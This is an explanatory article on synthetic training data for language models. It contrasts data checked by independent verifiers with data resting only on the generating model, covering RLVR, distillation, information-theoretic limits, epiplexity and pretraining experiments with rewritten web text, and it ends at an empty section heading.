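# Verifier-grounded and generator-grounded synthetic data, and which of them departs from human text

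## Learning from human text and from model output

Synthetic data is training data produced by a program or an AI model rather than written or recorded by a person. Developers now rely on it heavily to train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Early language models learned almost entirely from text written by people. Later ones also learn from solutions, programs and conversations written by another model or by an earlier version of the same model.

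Synthetic data comes in two kinds. Verifier-grounded data has passed a check that does not depend on the model, such as running a program or using a proof checker. Generator-grounded data has no such check, and its only support is the model that wrote it or a model of the same origin. The difference matters to a dispute about how AI systems learn. Some researchers, including David Silver and Richard Sutton, hold that human data can take AI only so far. Synthetic data may offer a way past that limit, depending on how a model learns from it, and so on the training methods that developers use.

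### Pretraining

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce writing, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Pretraining is the first stage. Developers gather text from the web, books, computer code and other documents, most of it by people, and train the model to predict each next token. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on language-model training, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and says that laboratories collect ten to twenty times as much as they finally use. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

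$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero if the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), a loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 0.1, and a loss of 1.8 means about 0.165. Training makes a very large number of small changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss on some batch of text.

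The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page about American politics might.

Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. The loss measures how well the model predicts the token that the writer put next, and it has no term for truth or usefulness. For example, 17 times 24 is 408, but if a web page gives the answer as 418, the loss on that page falls as the model puts more probability on 418. Pretraining favours correct arithmetic to the extent that people mostly write correct arithmetic, or that a rule which gives correct answers also predicts what they write.

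The term comes from robotics and control, where the simplest version of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. An engineer records what an expert did in each situation and trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to do the same. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies this to language, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the loss above is the standard behaviour-cloning loss. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) describe most language-model training as imitation learning, including the later fine-tuning on example answers.

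The label "imitation learning" describes the training target and leaves open how able the trained system may become. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list, which probably exists on the internet, where each line shows the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it well has to factor each product, which is far harder. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore need skills that the writers lacked, and the essay concludes that "imitator" is the wrong word for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly objects to treating the training task as a description of the trained system. Both points are fair and compatible with calling the method imitation learning, because training scores the model by how well it matches the human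 text, whatever it has to compute to do so.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

A base model that continues text is awkward to use, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good responses and apply the same next-token loss to them. Usually only the response tokens count towards the loss, because the aim is to produce answers rather than predict questions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, called this procedure "imitation learning".

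The response need not come from a person. In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a teacher model, which is usually larger and more capable. The word has two uses, which Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of the same course, separates. In the older, technical one, the student learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities for each next token. In current everyday use, the teacher writes responses and the student trains on the text. That second procedure is supervised fine-tuning with a different author, and a short identity shows why the author makes no difference to the method. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the text comes and $p$ the distribution of the model in training. The expected loss, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

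$$H(q, p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, the entropy of $q$, measures how unpredictable the author is, and training the student cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the author's, and is zero only when the two are the same. Lowering the expected loss therefore means moving the student's distribution towards the author's, whether $q$ is the population of human writers or another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, likewise describes distillation as a way for the student to imitate the teacher directly. It adds that distillation cannot by itself advance the most capable models, because it needs an existing teacher.

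A model trained on finished text always continues the author's words in training, but in use it continues its own. One odd token can lead it into a passage unlike any it trained on, where another error is more likely. Lambert cites a classical analysis from imitation learning, in which a student that departs from its teacher at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step, on the teacher's own examples, can accumulate a loss that grows with $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps. If the student practises on its own attempts and the teacher marks them, the loss grows only with $\epsilon L$. For language models, he treats this as more an analogy than a theorem. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* questions whether next-token prediction inherently causes errors to accumulate, and suggests that they come from how imperfectly models learn the data.

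The remedy has nonetheless become popular under the name on-policy distillation. The student generates a response, and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. Training then raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of those to which it assigns a lower one. The student learns from its own text, but training still moves it towards the teacher's behaviour.

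### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A policy chooses actions, a reward scores how good they were, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. For example, a thermostat could learn when to turn on the heater if it were rewarded whenever the room stayed near the right temperature. For a language model, the model is the policy and each token is an action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the end of the response, and its reward is usually a single number.

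The reward can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented training recipe, gave the method its name. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), RLVR became the standard new stage in making language models in 2025.

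Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, set the objective of RLVR beside the imitation loss. In slightly simplified notation, with $x$ for the prompt, supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^\star)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x)\big]$$

and RLVR maximises

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;\, y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

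The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $D$ is the dataset. The imitation loss requires prompts with complete responses $y^\star$ that a person or another model has already written. RLVR requires prompts and a verifier that assigns any response $y$ a reward $r(x, y)$, typically 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The model being trained writes the responses. To train on the question "What is 17 × 24?", the imitation loss requires a written answer, including the working if the model is to learn it, while RLVR requires only the question and either the number 408 or a calculator to compute it.

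A verifier can check an answer without having the correct one in advance. In his textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20, which has one correct result, 77, that a program can compare with the model's answer. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier instead runs the code on a few inputs and checks the outputs, so many different programs could pass. This is why Lambert and his co-authors on *Tulu 3* dropped their first name for the method, which referred to "ground truth" rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the method's input most generally, as pairs of a question and a verifier.

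The two objectives look further apart than the computations behind them. To improve the RLVR objective, a training program follows its gradient, the direction in which changes to the weights raise it fastest. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, write this as

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;\, y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

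The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ also appears in fine-tuning, and it pushes the model to make a given response more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, each update therefore pushes the model towards its own correct rollouts, and the others have no effect. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that failed rollouts get a negative weight and become less likely. Mathematically, RLVR differs from imitation in that the response comes from the model's own current policy and its weight comes from the verifier.

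Human text can still enter the RLVR objective in two ways. Zhao and colleagues point out that people usually write or select the questions and reference answers. Many versions also subtract a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as the model drifts from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training. Since the reference model learned largely from human text, the penalty keeps the trained model's output close to the way people write. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent work in setting $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty, though training still starts from a model that learned largely from human text.

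### Synthetic data, and the answer to 17 × 24

Definitions of "synthetic data" differ. Lambert's lecture uses the term for any training data generated at least partly by an AI model, such as a human question paired with a model's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for artificial information that imitates real-world data and comes from algorithms or simulations. This broader definition also covers the output of programs that involve no AI, such as a short script that prints a multiplication table.

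Model output is attractive largely because it is fast and cheap to produce. Lambert estimates that having a person choose between two responses costs one to ten dollars or more, while having a model do it costs less than a cent. Models now write prompts, answer them, compare the answers and help to verify results, so several steps of training can run on model output.

Suppose a developer asks a model to compute 17 × 24. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408. The developer adds this response to a training file because it came from a model that is usually good at arithmetic. Another developer gets the same response from the same model, but computes 17 × 24 on a calculator and adds the response because the two answers match.

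Both files now contain the same line, so reading them would not reveal which developer had used the calculator. If the model had written 398 by mistake, the error would have gone into the unchecked file for the next model to learn, and the checked file would have been empty.

The calculator checked only the final answer, 408. Lambert notes that a program can extract the final answer with a simple text pattern, however the model arrived at it. Faulty working that happened to end in 408 would therefore also have passed. Schools teach the method in the example, splitting 24 into 20 and 4, and a model can learn it from the many people who have written it out. A student trained on either file with the imitation loss learns the same method from text that contains no human-written sentences.

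Knowing who wrote a text is therefore not enough to tell how the learner learns. A student trained only on model-written text can still copy human habits indirectly, through the model that wrote it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the responses it trains on but still learns to imitate its teacher. In RLVR, a person may have written both the question and the reference answer, yet the model earns its reward without any human-written steps to copy. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what determined that a response was correct, and whether training rewarded the model for the result or for resembling a text.

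## What decides that a training example is correct

The two developers who asked a model for 17 × 24 saved the same line, and the calculator check mattered only because it would have rejected a wrong answer. The generator is the model that wrote the data, and here it "believes" a claim if it gives the claim a high probability and so tends to write it. A check makes data verifier-grounded only if its result does not depend on the generator's beliefs. A second model of the same origin (one that learned from much the same human text) is not independent in this way, so data that only such a model has approved is generator-grounded, like data with no check at all.

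### Four roles in making training data

Making training data from model output involves four roles: setting a task, writing a candidate answer, judging that answer, and using the result to update the model's weights. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first three roles proposer, solver and verifier, and describes systems in which one language model fills all three. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of the tasks, the source of the verdict and the optimiser, which updates the weights, separately.

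Whether synthetic data is verifier-grounded or generator-grounded depends only on what judges it. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), for example, a model called the Conjecturer takes a mathematical problem the system has not yet solved and writes a related, easier one. Another model, the Solver, makes several attempts at a proof. The compiler for Lean 4, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof, then marks each attempt 1 or 0. Models invent the extra problems and write all the proofs, but the accepted proofs are verifier-grounded because neither model can change the mark.

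The table lists the roles for four common methods. Rejection sampling means drawing many candidates, keeping those that pass a check and training on them.

| Method | Sets the task | Writes the candidate | Judges it | Changes the weights through | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from unchecked answers | A developer | A teacher model | Nothing apart from the teacher | Imitation loss | Generator-grounded |
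| Rejection sampling with a calculator | A developer | The model in training | The calculator | Imitation loss | Verifier-grounded |
| RLVR with a calculator | A developer | The model in training | The calculator | Reward | Verifier-grounded |
| Reinforcement learning on majority answers | A developer | The model in training | A vote among its own answers | Reward | Generator-grounded |

A task often comes with its own answer key or tests, and whoever wrote them helps decide which answers count as correct. Yang and colleagues classify verdicts by the evidence used to compute the score, regardless of how that evidence was produced. It can come from the model itself, such as its confidence in an answer, or from a stored reference. It can also come from an observable outcome, such as a program run, a proof checker's acceptance or the result of a game. Under the definitions above, a model's confidence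 is always generator-grounded, while a program run is normally verifier-grounded. A stored reference can be either, because a person or the generator may have produced the answer.

### The false-belief test

One question sorts most cases: if the generator held a false belief, would the accepted data carry it?

Suppose a teacher model has learned that Galileo invented the telescope, and it repeats this in an essay on the telescope's history. Spectacle makers in the Netherlands had telescopes before he did. A student model trained on the essay learns the same mistake, so the essay is generator-grounded. A review by a second model from the same family would probably not help, because that model learned from the same popular accounts.

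Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by four. This is wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year. If the tests include 1900, the function fails and is kept out of the training file, but if they include only 2023 and 2024, it passes and the error enters the file. An accepted program is therefore verifier-grounded only for the inputs that the tests cover, and its correctness on other inputs depends on the generator. If the generator also wrote the expected outputs, the tests could contain the same mistake as the program, so passing them would not show that the leap-year rule is correct.

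A training example can be grounded in a verifier in one part and not in another. Suppose a Lean file proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and an English comment adds that whenever a sum is even, both numbers must be odd. The comment is false, since 2 + 4 = 6, but the file passes because Lean checks the formal steps and ignores comments. Only the comment's correctness depends on the generator. The verifier therefore grounds only the properties it checks, not the whole example.

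The same holds for a solution with a correct final answer and faulty working, and for checks with a tolerance. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a verifier that measures errors exactly and accepts any answer within a set distance of the truth. Errors smaller than that distance can still pass from the generator into the accepted data.

The test covers only the generator's mistakes, so the verifier may still make its own. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, show for a simple statistical model that repeated retraining on filtered data converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth, including any bias in it. A human reviewer's check may or may not be independent of the generator. A person who runs the leap-year function on 1900 checks it independently, but a person who approves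 the telescope essay from memory may share the model's mistake, possibly because both learned it from the same books.

### Authorship, training method and teachers

This distinction is easy to confuse with three more familiar ones. The first is whether a person or a model wrote the text. A person's essay can contain the telescope error as easily as a model's, and Lean applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it.

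Another is the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, compare three methods by where an outside signal enters. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, nothing enters beyond the fixed dataset. In rejection sampling, the check decides which samples become training data. In RLVR, it sets the weight of each sample in the gradient. Let $a(x, y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let $s$ be the model's success rate on that prompt. Rejection sampling then trains the model on this distribution:

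$$p_{\text{acc}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)}{s}$$

Rejection sampling removes the failures and keeps the successes in their original relative proportions. The model then trains on the remaining samples with the ordinary imitation loss, so it learns to imitate its own successes. This makes rejection sampling an imitation method that uses verifier-grounded data. Reinforcement learning on majority answers instead works by trial and error, with a reward that comes from the generator.

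Li and colleagues argue that a simple pass or fail can be useful because it treats all passing responses as equal, whereas a reference solution specifies one particular text. They argue that what a model learns from a pass or fail is therefore less tied to one wording or subject and carries over more easily to other tasks. By the same argument, they conclude that if some accidental feature of the responses predicts the reward more simply than correctness does, the model will learn that feature first.

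The remaining distinction is whether a model learns from its own output or a teacher's. Liu and colleagues treat it as distillation when a stronger model proposes and verifies tasks for a weaker one, and reserve "self-evolution" for a model that fills these roles itself. This distinction is useful for asking whether a model needs a more capable predecessor, but it doesn't determine whether the data is verifier-grounded, because answers from either source may be checked with a calculator or added to the training data unchecked.

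### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory gives the distinction a mathematical form. The mutual information $I(A; B)$ measures, in bits, how much learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $R$ the human record of it, $M$ a model that learned from the record, and $Y$ a sample of the model's writing. If each depends on the world only through the one before it, they form a chain:

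$$W \to R \to M \to Y$$

The data processing inequality states that information about the world can only stay level or fall along such a chain:

$$I(W; Y) \le I(W; M) \le I(W; R)$$

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that the record and the model jointly hold about the world in two ways:

$$I(W; R, M) = I(W; R) + I(W; M \mid R) = I(W; M) + I(W; R \mid M)$$

The term $I(W; M \mid R)$ is the information about the world that the model could add for someone who already had the record. It is zero because the model learned about the world only from the record. Hence $I(W; M) = I(W; R) - I(W; R \mid M)$. Since mutual information is never negative, the model cannot contain more information about the world than the record does.

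For example, suppose $W$ is which of two new alloys conducts heat better, and both are equally likely beforehand, so the answer carries 1 bit of information. If the published record is right 90% of the time, it holds 0.53 bits about $W$. If the model learns the record's answer correctly with probability 0.95, the model is right 86% of the time and holds 0.42 bits. If a sample matches the model's answer with probability 0.95, the sample is right about 82% of the time, and a student trained on it starts from the 0.33 bits it holds.

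Random sampling does not help by itself, because the random draws that pick each token carry no information about the alloys. Li and colleagues point out that randomness supplies a variety of candidates but no way to choose among them. A laboratory can choose by measuring both alloys and rejecting every sample that names the wrong one. The sample and the laboratory's verdict together then identify the better alloy, with the verdict contributing the missing 0.67 bits.

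In general, let $V$ stand for the samples together with their verdicts, and $M'$ for the model after training on them. The limit becomes

$$I(W; M') \le I(W; M) + I(W; V \mid M)$$

The last term is the information the verdicts add about the world beyond what the model already had. If the model judges its own answers without consulting anything else, the verdicts depend only on the model and some random numbers, so the term is zero and the original limit applies again. If the verdicts depend directly on the world, information can reach $M'$ from $W$ without passing through the old model, so the chain no longer applies. The formula gives an upper bound, and a model may not learn everything the verdicts contain.

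*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same theorem to models that reason over several rounds. If a model sees the evidence only at the start, each later round works from the previous round's output, so information about the evidence cannot increase. A method that returns to the evidence at each verification step avoids this limit, much as the laboratory's measurement does.

The inequality also explains why a second model of the same origin does not count as a verifier here. Li and colleagues draw the line elsewhere: they count any signal that the current model's output does not wholly determine, including a fixed teacher or a frozen judge, as long as it stays stable during training. By their criterion such a judge can help, and the mathematics agrees, because the judge may have kept parts of the human record that the student lost. But if student and judge both learned about the world only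 from $R$, then

$$I(W; M, V) \le I(W; R)$$

In the alloy example, the judge could raise the student from 0.42 bits to at most 0.53. The looser criterion suits a developer who wants to know whether a given student can improve, but the stricter one is needed to determine whether data can take a model past the human record.

### How much one verdict can tell

A verdict of pass or fail is a small message, and its content depends on how often the model succeeds. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 16 and the checker makes no mistakes. An acceptance then carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. A rejection was likely anyway and carries only $-\log_2(15/16)$, about 0.09 bits. The average over all attempts is

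$$\tfrac{1}{16} \times 4 + \tfrac{15}{16} \times 0.093 \approx 0.34 \text{ bits}$$

A verdict carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when half the attempts succeed. When 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an acceptance carries about 10 bits, but acceptances are so rare that the average verdict carries about 0.01 bits.

If a model trained by rejection sampling learned to reproduce the distribution of its accepted responses exactly, the KL divergence of its new distribution from the old one would be $\log_2(1/s)$, which is again 4 bits when $s$ is 1/16. The check removes responses that held fifteen sixteenths of the model's probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

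These figures are the most a model can learn about the task from a verdict. If the model could perfectly predict the verdict on each attempt, the verdicts would give it no information, even if only 1 attempt in 16 passed. Estimates of how many bits reinforcement learning puts into a model build on the same arithmetic.

### Truths that already follow from the rules

The alloy example depended on a fact that nobody could deduce. Most verifier-grounded data concerns mathematics, programs and games, where the facts follow from axioms or rules. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 whatever the physical world is like. A theorem is already true given its axioms, and the rules of chess already determine the result of every position under perfect play.

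For such truths the calculation above appears to fail. A quantity with only one possible value has zero entropy, so nothing can hold any information about it, and the term $I(W; V \mid M)$ is zero for a perfect proof checker just as it is for a model that marks its own work. Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, gives a similar answer. If a program $f$ transforms $x$, then

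$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. A short program working on a short set of rules cannot produce anything complex in this sense, however long it runs.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. The training method is a short program, and so is minimax, which finds perfect play by working backwards from the end of every possible game. Yet AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, which the paper takes as a sign that the measures are wrong for the purpose.

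They reply that both measures assume an observer with unlimited time to compute, for whom the theorems add no information to the axioms. A language model, by contrast, can have learned the rules of multiplication and still be uncertain whether 8,633 is prime. Dividing by each prime in turn finds no factor until the 24th prime, 89, but checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication. The 4 bits of an acceptance therefore describe the uncertainty of a solver that has not done the computation.

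To measure information for an observer of this kind, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can predict a dataset $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

The first part, $|P|$, is the length of the program, and the second is the surprise that remains after the program's predictions. For the best program $P^\star$, the first part is the epiplexity, $S_T(X)$, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. A repeated pattern such as 010101 scores low on both. A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

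Deterministic computation can raise these quantities. The simplest proof uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is only $k$ bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to $n$. This increase is in apparent randomness, which nobody can learn from.

Finzi and colleagues studied learnable structure using cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells holding 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours' values. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, which makes simple repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly and there was little to learn. With rule 30, the loss did not fall, because the results were effectively random for the models. With rule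 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models received more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length and take the same number of steps, so the amount of learnable structure depended on what the computation did.

A related experiment with rule 54 shows how much epiplexity depends on the observer. Models that predicted the final row directly had to learn moving patterns and how they collide. Beyond a certain budget, models that wrote out intermediate rows did better, probably by applying the simple rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Similarly, a player with unlimited time would not need AlphaZero's knowledge of chess, since minimax would be enough.

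The theory is less complete than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that datasets exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which they describe as a very modest amount. Their practical estimates come from training neural networks, and the faster of their two methods relies on a heuristic. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) instead keeps the classical limit and describes computation as better access to information that the inputs already contain. Under either description, a model with limited time can gain from the result of a proof checker's computation that it did not carry out itself.

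Generators can also produce that gain without a verifier. Liu and colleagues observe that a model reworking its own knowledge creates no new Shannon information but can make more of the existing information learnable, for instance by reversing questions and answers so that training includes practice in the hard direction. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains a generator to write data with high epiplexity, without an external verifier. Further training on that data improved a language model's scores on language-understanding tests. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), pretraining on self-play data improved prediction on natural data that the model had never seen.

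Computation can therefore make generator-grounded data valuable too, so the amount of learnable structure does not distinguish it from verifier-grounded data. Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is true or useful for a given task. A generator that never carries when it multiplies would produce a table full of regular, learnable errors. Checking that table with a calculator is also a computation, and in Shannon's sense it adds no information to the rules of arithmetic. But the calculator's results do not depend on the generator's error, so the check would reject the wrong entries.

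## Data that rests on a generator alone

Nothing can check a children's story, an explanation of inflation or a polite reply to a complaint the way a calculator can check a multiplication table. Developers still train on large amounts of model-written text of this kind. They filter it mostly to remove duplicates, badly formatted examples and text that another model rates as poor, so a generator's mistake about inflation will usually get through.

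### Instructions and answers

In 2022 Wang, Kordi and colleagues published *Self-Instruct*, a method for growing a large set of instructions from a small one. They began with 175 human-written tasks, each with an example answer. In each round, a program showed eight instructions from the collection to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which wrote new instructions, any input they needed, and an answer to each. The program dropped instructions whose wording overlapped too much with existing ones, and tasks that a text model could not do, such as those about images. The rest joined the collection and could serve as examples in later rounds. The process produced about 52,000 instructions.

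No step checked whether the answers were right. One of the researchers inspected 200 examples and found the answer acceptable in 58% of them. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this output nevertheless raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. The original GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of following it, and even an example with a wrong answer shows that an answer should come next.

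The following year, researchers at Stanford University gave the same 175 seed tasks to a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 examples for less than $500. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples and called the result Alpaca. This was distillation, because Alpaca learned from a more capable model, whereas GPT-3 had trained on its own output.

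Developers now often have a strong teacher model answer a large collection of prompts. Lambert thinks these answers have largely replaced human-written ones in fine-tuning, and that they became reliable once models reached GPT-4's ability. The answers have also become much longer. By his estimates, Alpaca's examples contain about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt, because the teacher writes out its reasoning. Some developers check the final answers in such datasets, which grounds that part of the data in a verifier.

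The most capable models have no stronger teacher, so some developers use the same model with a hint as the teacher. Lambert describes how the programming software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. A judge model checks Composer's attempts for common mistakes and inserts a hint at each one it finds. Cursor then trains Composer to match the probabilities it gives when the hint is present, so that it later doesn't need the hint.

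### Textbooks and rewritten web pages

Pretraining needs far more text than fine-tuning, and developers have two main ways of generating it. One is to give a model a topic and ask for a textbook chapter, a story or an article. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) drew random keywords from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write chapters about them, often with exercises. They applied only light automatic filtering. The facts in such a chapter come from the generator's memory.

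The alternative is to give the model an existing web page to rewrite. Kang and colleagues asked for either clear, Wikipedia-style prose or a question-and-answer conversation. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried tables, tutorials, FAQs and mathematical word problems. The facts should come from the page, while the generator supplies the wording and format.

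Generators do not always stay faithful to their source documents. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, asked a model with 1 billion parameters to turn 1,000 web documents into questions and answers, among other formats. In 57% of cases, the answer was wrong or had no support in the document. They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding well-written text, agreement with the source and material the student model had not yet learned. Afterwards, 96% of the results agreed with the source.

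That figure comes from a small language model that Yu and Xiong trained to check whether a rewriting agrees with the original page. Its verdicts matched a larger model's 95% of the time. Their method makes the generator less likely to add false claims of its own, but the filter is still a language model, and it doesn't check whether the page is true. If the page wrongly credits Galileo with inventing the telescope, a faithful rewriting repeats the mistake.

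Synthetic pretraining sets have grown quickly. Cosmopedia, a 2024 collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, has about 25 billion tokens. SYNTH, from 2025, has 80 billion, and REWIRE, a set of rewritten web pages from the same year, has 400 billion. Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase, which has 486 billion tokens, by using a model with 1.7 billion parameters to convert web pages into four formats. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 352,000 for REWIRE, whose generator had 70 billion parameters.

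According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, the developers of the leading commercial models Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have all reported substantial use of rewritten text or gains from it.

### Mixing generated text into pretraining

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that train the same kind of model on different mixtures of data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where real text is very scarce. It starts with 164,000 web documents, totaling 200 million tokens, and generates up to 32 rewritings of each document. The table lists its main result alongside those of the other four studies.

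| Study | Model and training data | Synthetic text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, up to 200 billion tokens | One third rewritten pages, the rest web text | Same loss as web text alone after 5 to 10 times less training, at large budgets |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | Half rewritten as mathematical problems | Average score of 15.3, against 13.8 for the best web-only set |
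| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 40%, in several styles | Average accuracy of 63.7%, against 56.6% for web text alone |
| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion parameters, 4 billion real tokens | Rewritings that target what the student has not learned | Average accuracy of 58.6%, against 54.5% for repeating the real text |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million parameters, 200 million real tokens | 32 rewritings of each document | Loss of 3.41, against 3.55 for real text alone |

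Kim and colleagues measured the loss on real web text, although most of the added text came from a model. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, which means that the typical probability of the actual next token rose from about 2.9% to 3.3%. They estimate that without the added text, the student would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to improve by this amount. Joining the rewritings of each document into one long document raised this figure to 1.64, and inserting model-written reasoning between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

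The *BeyondWeb* result calls for more caution. DatologyAI sells data curation, and it rewrote pages it had selected for quality, while the web-only model trained on a set with little selection. A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 45.5% after training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, and 49.2% when rewritten versions of those pages replaced the second pass.

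Generated text usually works best when mixed with human text. Kang and colleagues found that models learned no faster from rewritten pages alone than from web pages, and that textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds stayed behind. Niklaus and colleagues also got higher scores from mixtures than from synthetic text alone for all four of their formats. The gap was 2 points for tutorials but only 0.1 for mathematical problems, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

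Kang and colleagues put the best share of rewritten pages at about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found a peak between 60% and 80%. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages and measured the loss on human-written text. Niklaus and colleagues used pages selected for educational quality and measured scores on test questions, many of which look more like the rewritten formats than like ordinary web pages. These differences could account for much of the gap, so neither figure is a general rule.

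### Why unchecked text can help

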